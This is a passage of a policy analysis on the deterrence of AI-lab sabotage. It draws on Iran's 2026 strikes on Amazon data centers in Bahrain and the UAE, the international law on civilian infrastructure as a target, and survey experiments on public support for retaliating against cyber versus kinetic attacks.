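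The case for calibrated retaliation is that it ended the round of fighting it was meant to end. On June 23, 2025, after Iran fired missiles at one of the most important US bases abroad, President Trump chose to announce a ceasefire. The United States and Iran then avoided open war for 249 days, which is as much as a signal can reasonably be expected to achieve. The return to war the next year does not show that the signal failed, because the war grew out of an underlying dispute that had been left unresolved.

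When Trump announced the new war, he cited Iran's nuclear weapons program and missile development and complained that Iranian negotiators had stalled, according to the Center for Israel Education (2026). The nuclear program had already survived U.S. air strikes in 2025. After those strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The June ceasefire did not resolve any of these issues.

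Iran's mild, calibrated response may even have made the next attack more likely by teaching Washington that bombing Iran would bring little retaliation. That would explain why Iran abandoned restraint in 2026, though the killing of its supreme leader is enough to explain it. The evidence for this harsher interpretation is thin, because Trump had other motives. He also urged Iranians to change their government, an aim that officials had denied in June 2025.

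Fighting continued on and off after the first weeks of the new war. A two-week ceasefire in April was followed within hours by new attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026). Trump said the nuclear program was the key sticking point in the talks that followed, according to Commersant. The two countries signed a memorandum of understanding in June but exchanged strikes again that month, according to Jewish Insider's *U.S., Iran trade weekend strikes, testing fragile peace deal* (2026). By the summer, at least 21 American service members had died, according to Task & Purpose's *Tracking America's latest conflict*.

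Calibration ended one round of fighting but could not remove the reason for the next. Supporters of MAIM would face the same problem. If a rival still wants the capability, each attack delays it, and the attacker must then decide whether to attack again. The delay is valuable only if the two governments use it to reach an agreement, as Iran and the six powers did in 2015.

### How well the comparison fits AI

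A rival would find an attack on an AI laboratory harder to interpret than Iran's case suggests. Everyone understood why Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants, but the motive for attacking a laboratory that serves hospitals, advertisers and a defense ministry would be less obvious. The laboratory's government could more easily dismiss the attack as a commercial matter, but it could also more easily misread it.

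Damage to a nuclear plant is also easier to measure than damage to AI infrastructure. Inspectors could count centrifuges at Natanz and weigh uranium, yet experts still disagreed about whether Stuxnet had delayed Iran by years or not at all. AI has no inspectors and no agreed unit of progress, so a saboteur would struggle to learn whether it had delayed its rival enough, and a nervous one might attack again just because it could not tell.

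AI development is harder to set back because developers can save copies of their work. Suppose a company saves its training run every six hours, and a cyberattack on the cooling stops work for ten days. The company loses those ten days and at most six hours of progress. A rival would have to succeed about nine times to cause a three-month delay, which is longer than Slayton thought Stuxnet achieved, and the company would be on guard after the first attack. Destroying the chips, like destroying centrifuges, would do more lasting damage. But that would probably require physical force, so the weakness of cyberattacks could lead a determined saboteur to escalate to a physical attack, as may have happened in Iran.

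Iran's enriched uranium survived the loss of the centrifuges that made it, and an AI model's weights could likewise survive the loss of the computers that trained them. Inspectors lost track of a few hundred kilograms of uranium after the 2025 strikes. Anyone trying to confirm that a model had been destroyed would have to find every copy of its weights.

Iran could announce its strike on Al Udeid in advance because it did not need to destroy anything in particular. Stuxnet and the June bombing had to disable their targets, so the attackers kept them secret. Anyone sabotaging AI infrastructure would have the same reason for secrecy. Al Udeid is therefore a better model for the victim's retaliation than for the sabotage. A government whose laboratory had been attacked could announce a limited strike on an empty facility, say it had responded adequately, and stop.

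Whether a state keeps its retaliation small depends partly on the balance of power. Iran had good reason to do so because it had no nuclear weapons and faced two stronger opponents. Israel and the United States could bomb its territory without risking nuclear retaliation. The United States and China are more evenly matched, and both have nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war might stop either from bombing the other's data centers, which would make the more severe steps of escalation less likely than they were in Iran. But if one did bomb a data center, the victim would be strong enough to answer with more than a token strike, and its leaders would find it harder to justify a weak response to their public.

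## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in 2026

In the war that began on February 28, 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later declared a list of technology companies legitimate targets for allegedly helping the American and Israeli armed forces. The strikes are the closest precedent so far for a missile strike on a military-linked AI laboratory. Iran gave reasons for its attacks, unlike Russia after the Viasat attack, but the reasons changed from one attack to the next.

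### The drone strikes of March 1

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began the war, drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon confirmed the damage to all three sites on March 2, and said it included structural damage, interrupted power and further damage from the water used on the fires (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press). Banking apps, corporate services and financial platforms in the region stopped working, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The disruption stayed local, unlike the worldwide outages that software faults have caused at AWS.

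Amazon designs its cloud to keep running if it loses a data center. It divides the cloud into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centers. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, so that data can pass between them quickly. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that when one data center fails, others usually take over seamlessly. He said that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

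This design works well against accidents, which rarely disable two zones at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same week is about 3 in 10,000:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

An enemy that has disabled one zone can attack the next, so the failures are not independent. AWS lost one zone in Bahrain in March and a second in April. It later admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a reprint of a Reuters report. A defense ministry's backup system can therefore calm a crisis only if the attacker can't reach it, and a second building in the same small country may not be far enough away.

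### The lists of companies and the April strike

On March 11, Iran's semi-official Tasnim news agency said the Guards had published a list of "Iran's new targets". The list included cloud infrastructure that Google, Microsoft and Oracle owned in Israel and some Gulf states, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. About two weeks later, Amazon said drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again.

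A longer list followed on March 31, naming 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Boeing and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Guards accused them of enabling Israeli and American "terror operations" through their information and AI technologies. Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society describes the accusation more narrowly, as suspected support for American intelligence operations. The Guards also told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces.

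Reports differ on whether Amazon was on the list. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* includes it among the threatened companies, but it isn't one of the twelve that The Express Tribune names. Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain about a day later.

Several partial accounts together make it very likely that Iran hit an Amazon site in that strike. Bahrain's Interior Ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian strike, but didn't name the company. DigiBangla Tech News' *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the damage was to AWS. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. The Guards said they had targeted Amazon's cloud center as one of seven sites linked to the United States and Israel, in response to assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain,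 threatens more attacks*. In September, AWS disclosed that it had lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, but it did not connect the loss to this strike.

Iran's simultaneous claim to have hit Oracle is much weaker than its claim about Amazon. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, listed both companies among those whose sites Iran claimed to have hit. Oracle denied that Iran had hit its Dubai data center, according to the blog post *Iran Threatens Retaliatory Strike on Stargate AI Project in UAE* by Another Day in the Empire.

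In early April, an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities if the United States damaged Iran's power plants, according to Tom's Hardware. The accompanying video singled out Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data center in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

### The cruise-missile claim of July 21

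Fighting between the United States and Iran flared up again in July, despite the memorandum they had signed in June. On July 21, the Guards said that several cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. They also said they had fired at American air defenses and radar there, according to Kamiar in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. The stated reason was an American attack the day before on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, which Iran called a civilian facility.

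Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed the attack when the press reported it. Thubron (2026), in *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, notes that Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months. BTW Media adds that Amazon's status page showed no new damage, but this is weak evidence against Iran's claim. Amazon had last updated the public about the region on April 30, and a region that is already down can hardly show another failure.

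If the missiles did land, they probably did less harm than "destroyed" suggests, because most customers had moved their work elsewhere before April. Iran could announce a dramatic retaliation against a famous American company while inflicting little additional loss, much as its missiles hit a largely empty base at Al Udeid in 2025. But Iran may not have meant to limit the damage this time. It says it fired at active American air defenses in the same operation, and there is no report of a warning.

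| Date | What Amazon or a government confirmed | What Iran claimed | Iran's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain | Responsibility for attacks on data centers in both countries | American attacks on civilian installations in Iran |
| About March 24 | Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain | No separate claim reported | The same general reason |
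| About April 1 | A fire at an unnamed company's site in Bahrain; AWS lost a second zone that month | A strike on Amazon's center, one of seven sites | Assassinations |
| Early April | Nothing; Oracle reportedly denied it | A strike on Oracle's data center in Dubai | No separate reason reported |
| July 21 | Nothing at the time | Cruise missiles "destroyed" Amazon's main site in Bahrain | The attack on Darkhovin |

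### The lasting damage

AWS announced on September 15 that it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three zones in the UAE. It said it had run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 computing services still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored only five at each. The company promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

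Viasat stabilized its network within days of the 2022 cyberattack, whereas AWS was still replacing infrastructure in the UAE more than six months after the drone strikes. The comparison isn't exact, since Iran attacked Bahrain more than once and repair crews had to work in a war zone. Still, it supports the suspicion that a saboteur who needs a long delay would find cyberattacks inadequate and turn to physical force. The strikes also showed the value of backups abroad, since customers who had them could restart in another region, while those who had kept everything in Bahrain may have lost it permanently.

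A laboratory that kept copies of its model weights on another continent would still lose the computers in a data center destroyed by a strike. The Wall Street Journal reports that AI data centers cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, and that they are easier targets than the cloud facilities Iran hit because they are larger.

### Why Iran chose data centers

Iran gave separate reasons for when it attacked and for what it attacked. It always justified the timing by something its enemies had just done, such as an assassination or the bombing of the Darkhovin nuclear plant. It justified the choice of a data center by accusing Amazon of military and intelligence work. If that alleged work had been its whole reason for attacking, Iran would have had no need to wait for an attack on a nuclear plant.

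Iran also used a much broader test than whether a company did military work. Zolfaghari's threat covered "all similar companies within the region that have American shareholders", a description a company could meet without ever having sold anything to an army. The March 31 list included Apple and Tesla along with Boeing, a major arms manufacturer, so any test of military involvement must have been loose.

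An economic motive explains more of the pattern of Iran's strikes. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprint of a CNN article, describes a strategy of responding to military power by inflicting economic damage. Iran also targeted refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. Mohammed Soliman (2026) argues that Iran designed the March strikes to make investors hesitate over the Gulf's AI plans.

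Soliman thought this had failed, because the reasons to build in the Gulf had not changed. Four months later the evidence was mixed. OpenAI, the planned first tenant of a large Abu Dhabi complex, had still not signed a lease there, according to people familiar with the project. But Amazon and Microsoft said they would still open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by the Wall Street Journal, compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, saying that hitting two scares the others off.

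Data centers were a small part of Iran's campaign. By September it had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles toward the UAE, and fewer than one in a thousand of them account for the two confirmed direct hits on data centers there. The UAE's defenses may have shot down many others aimed at data centers. Even so, these numbers are not evidence that disabling American military AI was a central aim of the war.

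### Whether the sites did military work

Amazon does work for the American armed forces. They have used AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, and Amazon was one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's agreements on classified networks. The Pentagon announced those agreements on May 1, two months after the first drone strikes, so Iran could have relied on the announcement in July but not in March.

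Neither fact shows that military work ran in the buildings Iran hit. AWS has 39 regions worldwide, and classified American work requires specially approved facilities, so it is unlikely to have run at an ordinary commercial site in the Gulf. Unclassified work could more plausibly have run there. The armed forces did not disclose whether the strikes affected their operations, and they might have kept quiet either way.

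The known customers were mostly civilian. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) lists banks, government agencies, energy companies and logistics operators among the users of the Bahrain region. Some may well have supplied American bases. But storing invoices for a trucking company that delivers food to a base does not make a data center military-linked. If it did, almost every commercial site near a base would count.

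Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (May 2026) made a more serious argument on Iran's side. It argued that Washington had treated investment in Gulf data centers as a loyalty test and then also given the centers a military use. If so, Iran's accusation had some basis. But it would still have to be true of the particular buildings in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran's published accusations were about companies rather than specific buildings.

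Iran may nevertheless have believed its accusation. News reports in the first weeks of the war described commercial AI helping the United States choose targets in Iran, and a government under bombardment had little reason to assume that American cloud companies were uninvolved. The accusation was therefore partly grounded with respect to the companies, but there was no support for it at the specific sites. Iran probably used it mainly to justify attacks it wanted to make for economic reasons.

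A company deciding where to build may care little whether an attacker has evidence that a data center serves a military or is using that claim as a pretext. An attacker can target a data center without knowing which models run there if the owner's military contracts are public and the attacker treats all the owner's property alike.

### Whether the sites were lawful targets

International law generally protects civilian infrastructure unless an army uses it for military purposes, as the trade publication Capacity noted after the Guards threatened the technology companies. Iran would therefore have to show that each site contributed to military action and that hitting it brought a definite advantage. The attacks were physical, so the dispute over whether deleting data is an "attack" does not apply.

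Iran's case would be strongest if a server in Bahrain had processed intelligence for strikes on Iranian territory. That use would satisfy the first condition, and destroying the server would satisfy the second if the Americans could not easily move the work elsewhere. Having mostly civilian customers would not protect the building, but Iran would still have to weigh the expected harm to them.

Public evidence doesn't support that case. Amazon's contracts elsewhere don't establish how a site in Bahrain was used, and an attacker must do everything feasible to verify its target. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker in doubt to presume that places normally used for civilian purposes are civilian. Iran has not ratified the protocol, however, and could deny that this presumption binds it.

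The July attack, if it happened, would be the hardest to defend. The region had been offline for more than three months, so it could hardly have been contributing to American operations, even if it had before. Iran could argue that it was preventing Amazon from restoring the site, but that argument would depend on a plan to use the site for military purposes, and Iran offered no evidence of one.

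Retaliation is also a weak legal justification for the strikes. An American attack on a civilian power plant would not turn an Amazon building into a military objective. Reprisals are otherwise unlawful attacks meant to force an enemy back into compliance with the law, and Additional Protocol I forbids them against civilian objects. Some states do not fully accept that prohibition, but a state relying on the older law of reprisals would still have to keep its response proportionate and aim it at stopping the violations. It would have difficulty justifying a response directed at Bahrain or the UAE.

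The economic argument would be somewhat stronger under the broad American view that objects sustaining a war are lawful targets. Washington could hardly object to that principle, but it could more easily dispute its application here, because oil sales that fund an army are much more closely connected to fighting than a bank's customer records in Abu Dhabi.

The strikes raise a separate problem because the sites were in the UAE and Bahrain, so Iran was also using force against those states. According to Kamiar, Tehran threatened in July to target facilities in the region "made available to or used by US forces". The threat echoes a rule in the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, under which a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression. Even if that rule gave Iran a right to fight Bahrain, Iran would still have had to limit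 its attacks there to military objectives.

The same test applies to Iran's enemies. If American or Israeli forces bombed an Iranian university's computing center, they would have to show what that center did. Missile research in other departments of the university would not be enough.

### How the owners and governments responded

Amazon treated the attacks as a problem of keeping its services running. It told customers to move their data, offered billing relief and issued technical updates on what it could restore. It had customers to reassure and assets in several Gulf states, so it had good commercial reasons to avoid arguing with Iran about military work.

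Bahrain's Interior Ministry publicly attributed the April fire to an Iranian strike but did not name the company. In September, Emirati officials were considering ways to protect future data centers. They had discussed putting them underground and installing anti-drone defenses nearby, according to people familiar with the talks. The UAE's Foreign Ministry did not answer the Wall Street Journal's questions that month. Reuters reported that the UAE was also considering spreading a major AI project across several sites. The UAE allowed some organizations to store data abroad, although it normally has strict rules about keeping data in the country.

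In July, President Trump vowed to punish Iran "many times over" for the recent deaths of three American soldiers in Jordan and Iraq. The Guards' claim about Amazon came at about the same time, and American officials had not responded to it when Kamiar and Thubron reported it. This fits the pattern at Al Asad and Al Udeid, where the American reaction depended more on casualties than on the military value of the target. However, this is only one comparison, and it is uneven because the soldiers' deaths were established while the damage to Amazon was not.

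Timing alone also can't identify an American strike as retaliation for the data centers. American forces were already attacking Iran when the first drones hit Amazon in March, and they had been attacking for ten days when the Guards made their claim in July, so more bombing was likely anyway.

| Question | United States | Bahrain and the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| What did the target do for the armed forces, and who knew? | Amazon's military contracts were public, but no known evidence placed military work at these sites | Some government agencies were customers; any military use is unclear |
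| What did the victim call the attack? | Officials had not commented on the July claim when the press reported it | Bahrain called the April attack an Iranian strike on a company's facility |
| What did it do in return? | It was already bombing Iran, and Trump's threat in July was about soldiers' deaths | The UAE looked for ways to protect data centers and let some data leave the country |
| Did the exchange climb or stop? | The war paused in April and June and flared up again in July, with no sign that the data centers caused either change | Iran renewed its threats in October and November |

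### Limits of the comparison

As with Viasat, the answers in the table are weak evidence of whether an attack on a data center would start a war, because the war had already begun when Iran struck. A government that is bombing another country every night also has few stronger responses left.

The location probably also made restraint easier for Washington. A drone strike on an AWS data center in Virginia would have crossed one of Kahn's main thresholds, an attack on an enemy's homeland. Iran's missiles could not reach the United States, and American property in the Gulf was one of the few targets within range whose loss might worry American investors. A rival such as China has many other ways to hurt the American economy, so it might not choose the same targets.

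These were general cloud facilities too. There is no sign that Iran interrupted the training of a frontier model or cut off an AI service that American commanders needed. If it had, the lack of a distinct American response would have been much stronger evidence of restraint.

### Military AI work as a declared reason for attack

The war shows that a state's armed forces will publicly name a company's AI work as grounds for attacking it. The Guards did so on March 31 and hit an American cloud provider within about a day. The Guards' statement didn't depend on proof about any particular building, and it covered companies with very different relationships to the armed forces. A laboratory with a Pentagon contract can't assume that an enemy will distinguish the team that serves the Pentagon from the laboratory's other offices and data centers.

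Declarations of this kind can also deter attacks. Andreas Krieg, a lecturer in security studies at King's College London, thought a later Iranian threat was meant for the governments in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as much as for Washington, according to Tabnak's *تهدید محسن رضایی را باید جدی گرفت*. The Gulf states have invested heavily in data centers and might urge the United States not to resume its attacks. If that pressure works, Iran would gain more from threatening the data centers than from hitting them.

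Krieg was discussing an October interview with Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei said Iran would target American technology assets across the region if the United States attacked again, according to PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). Iranian media explained the importance of such sites mainly in economic terms. Mehr News Agency's *Persian Gulf Internet, AI Infrastructures within Iran’s reach* conceded that they "may appear unrelated to the military sphere" and stressed how much of the region's commerce depended on them.

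On November 30, Rezaei extended the threat to data centers that American companies were still building. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he told CNN (quoted in Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). According to International Business Times UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, he predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929 but named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

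The prediction was exaggerated. About six analysts consulted by CNN expected that sustained attacks would seriously damage the Gulf's economies but leave the American economy and the global internet largely intact, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. The threat is more useful as evidence of what Iran considers worth attacking. A half-built data center is not being used by any military. If its owner gave up every military contract, the justification the Guards cited in March would no longer apply, but Rezaei's reason for attacking it would remain.

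## Survey experiments on public support for retaliation

A survey experiment can separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the target, which comparing past attacks can't do. Researchers write versions of a story that differ in one detail, give each respondent one version at random, and ask how the government should respond. If half the respondents read that a missile wrecked a power plant and half read that hackers did the same damage, any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the weapon.

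Most of these experiments suggest that people want a milder response to a cyberattack than to a physical attack with the same effects, though the difference is often small. They provide much less evidence on how a target's military role affects support for retaliation.

### The same damage from different weapons

In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published an experiment on Americans' support for retaliation. Schneider's slides, which the research firm NSI (2018) published, appear to show its design. Respondents read one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. The researchers then measured support for retaliatory air strikes.

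*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kreps and Schneider found the public reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack, even when its effects matched those of a conventional attack. The suggested explanation is that people want revenge but also associate the virtual world with a lower level of threat.

In an article for general readers, Kreps and Schneider argued that if the United States means to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, it has to make that threat believable despite the public's hesitation to retaliate. A rival planning to sabotage a data center might see that hesitation as a reason to doubt the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left room for a nuclear response to attacks on infrastructure.

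Other surveys also find restraint. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that Americans seemed to think a cyberattack justified responding in kind but not with a conventional military attack. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an online experiment in which about 52 percent of 800 respondents chose to de-escalate a crisis, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred to escalate with offensive operations.

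### Whether anyone dies

Kreps and Das found in 2017 that support for air strikes was much higher after a cyberattack that caused American casualties than after one that caused economic losses.

Shandler and his co-authors tested the effects of deaths and the type of attack in the same experiment. In October 2018, they recruited 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Most watched a realistic television news report about an attack on a railway, while a control group watched nothing. In the lethal versions, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the others, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars through passengers' credit cards. Respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on the attacker's military and civilian targets, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely).

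| Attack on the railway | United States | Britain | Israel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, no deaths | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |
| Kinetic, no deaths | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Cyber, seven deaths | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Kinetic, seven deaths | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |

Shandler and colleagues conclude that a cyberattack crosses a threshold once it kills, and then produces as much support for retaliation as a kinetic attack. Their averages fit a simpler explanation about as well, in which the weapon and the deaths each matter a little and there is no threshold. Support was 0.21 points higher after the kinetic attack than after the cyberattack when nobody died, and 0.16 points higher when seven people did. Deaths added about 0.2 points whichever weapon the attackers used.

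These effects are small on a six-point scale. Respondents one step further to the right on a seven-point political scale supported retaliation more by about the same amount. Among the Americans alone, the differences between the four attacks could easily have been due to chance. Only about 120 Americans saw each version, enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 points, so the choice of weapon may still matter to them.

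The experiment also suggests why sabotage of a laboratory might leave the public calm. Anger explained part of the support for retaliation, and the cyberattack without deaths caused the least anger of the four. Stopping a training run for ten days would probably anger people even less than stealing from their credit cards.

### Doubt about the attacker

In the railway experiment, nobody had yet identified the cyberattacker. Hedgecock and Sukin later tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Responding to uncertainty* (2023). They varied the weapon, the damage, the certainty about who was responsible and how long it took to find out. Certainty and timing, which they group as "covertness", had the largest influence on support for retaliation. The scale of the damage had no detectable influence, and support was high regardless.

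That result is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of casualties that Kreps and Das found. Different outcome measures may explain part of the conflict. Their largest effect was on support for air strikes, and people may favor some kind of retaliation after almost any attack but support bombing only after attacks that kill. For AI infrastructure, support for bombing is the more relevant measure.

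Shandler's team asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), one scenario has intelligence agencies 70 percent certain that China attacked the United States, and the other has them 40 percent certain that Britain did. The scenarios also stated the proposed form of retaliation and the chance of escalation.

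The resulting article, *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, reports that support for retaliation fell as certainty about the culprit fell, but how much it fell depended on the suspect. Respondents gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. Party loyalties also affected how people interpreted incomplete evidence. If someone sabotaged an American laboratory anonymously, many Americans might therefore be willing to punish China on evidence they would consider too weak against Britain. Leaving an attack unclaimed probably still gives the saboteur some protection from public anger, though rivals get the least.

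### A cyberattack on American troops

The experiments on power plants and railways concern civilian infrastructure. The best evidence on attacks against military targets comes from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), which reports a survey of 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In the scenario, attackers crossed into Somalia and caused four casualties among American soldiers and eight among Somali civilians. Each cadet read about either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadet then picked one response from a list that included doing nothing, denouncing the attack, imposing sanctions, and launching cyber or kinetic operations against insurgents or a state.

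After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose a response that the researchers classified as escalation, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. This does not show that the cadets wanted harsher retaliation for cyberattacks, because the researchers measured escalation relative to the original attack. Bombing counted as escalation after a cyberattack but not after a bombing. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because the harshest response on the list only matched that attack. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and show that the answers still differed from what random choices would produce.

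About a third of the cadets would have answered a cyberattack with kinetic force, while 12 percent would have answered an armed attack with a cyber operation. A majority in every group wanted some kind of military response. The attacker's identity affected support for a kinetic attack on a state more than the weapon did. The share of cadets who chose that response was about 8 percentage points lower after a cyberattack than after an armed one, and about 21 points lower when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran than when they were Iran's own army.

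Many cadets cited proportionality or the risk of a larger war as reasons for their choice. One wrote that a cyberattack would be better because a physical attack "might escalate the conflict too much".

The difference between these cadets and the 800 online respondents, of whom only 18 percent wanted to escalate offensively, may not be due to the military target. The cadets were training to be officers, their scenario involved casualties, and the two groups chose from different lists of options, any of which could explain the result.

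### Four attacks on an AI laboratory

No published experiment appears to vary whether a sabotaged AI laboratory works for the armed forces, and the experiments described above don't vary whether a company or the state owns the target. Research on nuclear war has varied whether an attack hits a military base, a nuclear site or a civilian facility, but it involves bombs and nuclear weapons rather than sabotage. A laboratory with a Pentagon contract is also much less obviously military than a base.

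The existing results can still be used to make rough predictions about four attacks:

| Attack | Likely public support for force | Nearest evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, on a commercial laboratory | Lowest | Cyberattacks on a power plant and a railway | Evidence from other civilian targets |
| Kinetic, on a commercial laboratory | Somewhat higher, especially if staff die | Kinetic attacks on the same targets | Evidence from other civilian targets |
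| Cyber, on a military-linked laboratory | Probably higher than for a commercial laboratory | Cadets' responses to a cyberattack on troops | Mostly inference |
| Kinetic, on a military-linked laboratory | Highest | Cadets' responses to an armed attack on troops | Mostly inference |

Both the public and the cadets were more restrained after cyberattacks than after kinetic attacks, which gives some support for expecting that difference whether the target is a commercial or a military-linked laboratory. The expected difference between the two kinds of laboratory has no experimental support. It rests on the reasonable but untested expectation that people will want their government to defend its armed forces.

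It is therefore unknown whether a cyberattack on a military-linked laboratory would produce more support for retaliation than a missile strike on an empty commercial one. In the railway experiment, changing a cyberattack to a kinetic attack added about 0.2 points of support. If a laboratory's military contract also added 0.2, the two attacks would produce about the same support. If the contract added 0.5, the cyberattack would produce more. If most respondents didn't care about the contract, or had never heard of it, the missile strike would produce more.

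Holding the damage constant also understates how much the choice of weapon would matter in practice, because a missile is far more likely than a cyberattack to kill a laboratory's staff. In the railway experiment, the more realistic comparison is between a cyberattack without deaths, at 3.02, and a kinetic attack with deaths, at 3.42. That gap is about twice the effect of the weapon alone. A saboteur that avoided deaths in a kinetic attack would keep about half of the advantage of a cyberattack without deaths, but it could hardly be sure of avoiding deaths.

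A suitable experiment would not be difficult. Respondents could all read about the same outage at the same laboratory, while researchers randomly varied whether hackers or a missile caused it and whether the laboratory served advertisers or military intelligence. If answers varied as much as they did in the railway experiment, researchers would need about 540 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Researchers should also ask what respondents think the attacker intended. A military contract might raise support for force because people see the incident as an attack on their army or because they think a war is coming, and a government could respond differently to those two beliefs.

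### From the public to leaders

The public doesn't decide whether to retaliate, so these results matter only if leaders share its views or fear its reaction. There is good evidence that leaders fear its reaction. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favored it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion.

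The cadets are only slightly closer to decision-makers than the general public is. They will soon be junior officers, who may help decide on a limited response in the field but won't decide whether to bomb another country. Earlier research cited by Sukin and Hedgecock also found cadets more hawkish than civilians, so a president's advisers might be more cautious than the sample. The same article cites survey data from political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, who considered an attack's visibility important when judging its intensity, which is consistent with the public's milder response to cyberattacks.

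Leaders can also influence public opinion. Kreps and Das found that when both American parties accepted the finding about who was responsible, public support rose for a wide range of responses. A president who wanted to avoid a conflict over a sabotaged laboratory could keep the evidence secret or emphasize its doubts. One who wanted to retaliate could brief both parties and stress the laboratory's work for the troops. Public opinion is therefore a weaker constraint after a covert cyberattack than after a visible missile strike.

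### From Americans to Chinese respondents

American responses are even weaker evidence of how the Chinese public would respond. None of the experiments above sampled people in China, although a Chinese laboratory could just as easily be the one sabotaged.

Support for retaliation can vary widely by nationality. In the three-country experiment, average support after the lethal kinetic attack was 4.23 in Israel and 2.80 in Britain, a gap more than twice the largest difference between any two attacks within one country. Part of the gap may reflect the samples, because the Israeli respondents leaned further to the right. Even so, nobody could have predicted the Israeli level of support from the British answers. The ranking of the four attacks was more consistent, at least at the bottom, since the cyberattack without deaths produced the least support in all three countries. It would be reasonable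 to guess that such an attack would also produce the least support among Chinese respondents, but not to estimate their level of support from these results.

In small crisis games that accompanied the online experiment described by The Monkey Cage, participants who played Chinese leaders tended to wait and gather intelligence before doing anything escalatory. These games are no substitute for evidence from China, because they show only how the players expected Beijing to act, and those expectations may be wrong.

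Researchers can survey people in China about military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. They found that the public accepted military AI under some conditions, and that people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more. They did not ask about retaliation, and support for using AI in the armed forces doesn't imply a wish to fight over it. Even a good Chinese survey wouldn't show how much public opinion affects the Communist Party's leaders, who may worry about nationalist anger but don't face the electoral pressure that Israeli legislators do.

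### Deciding what happened

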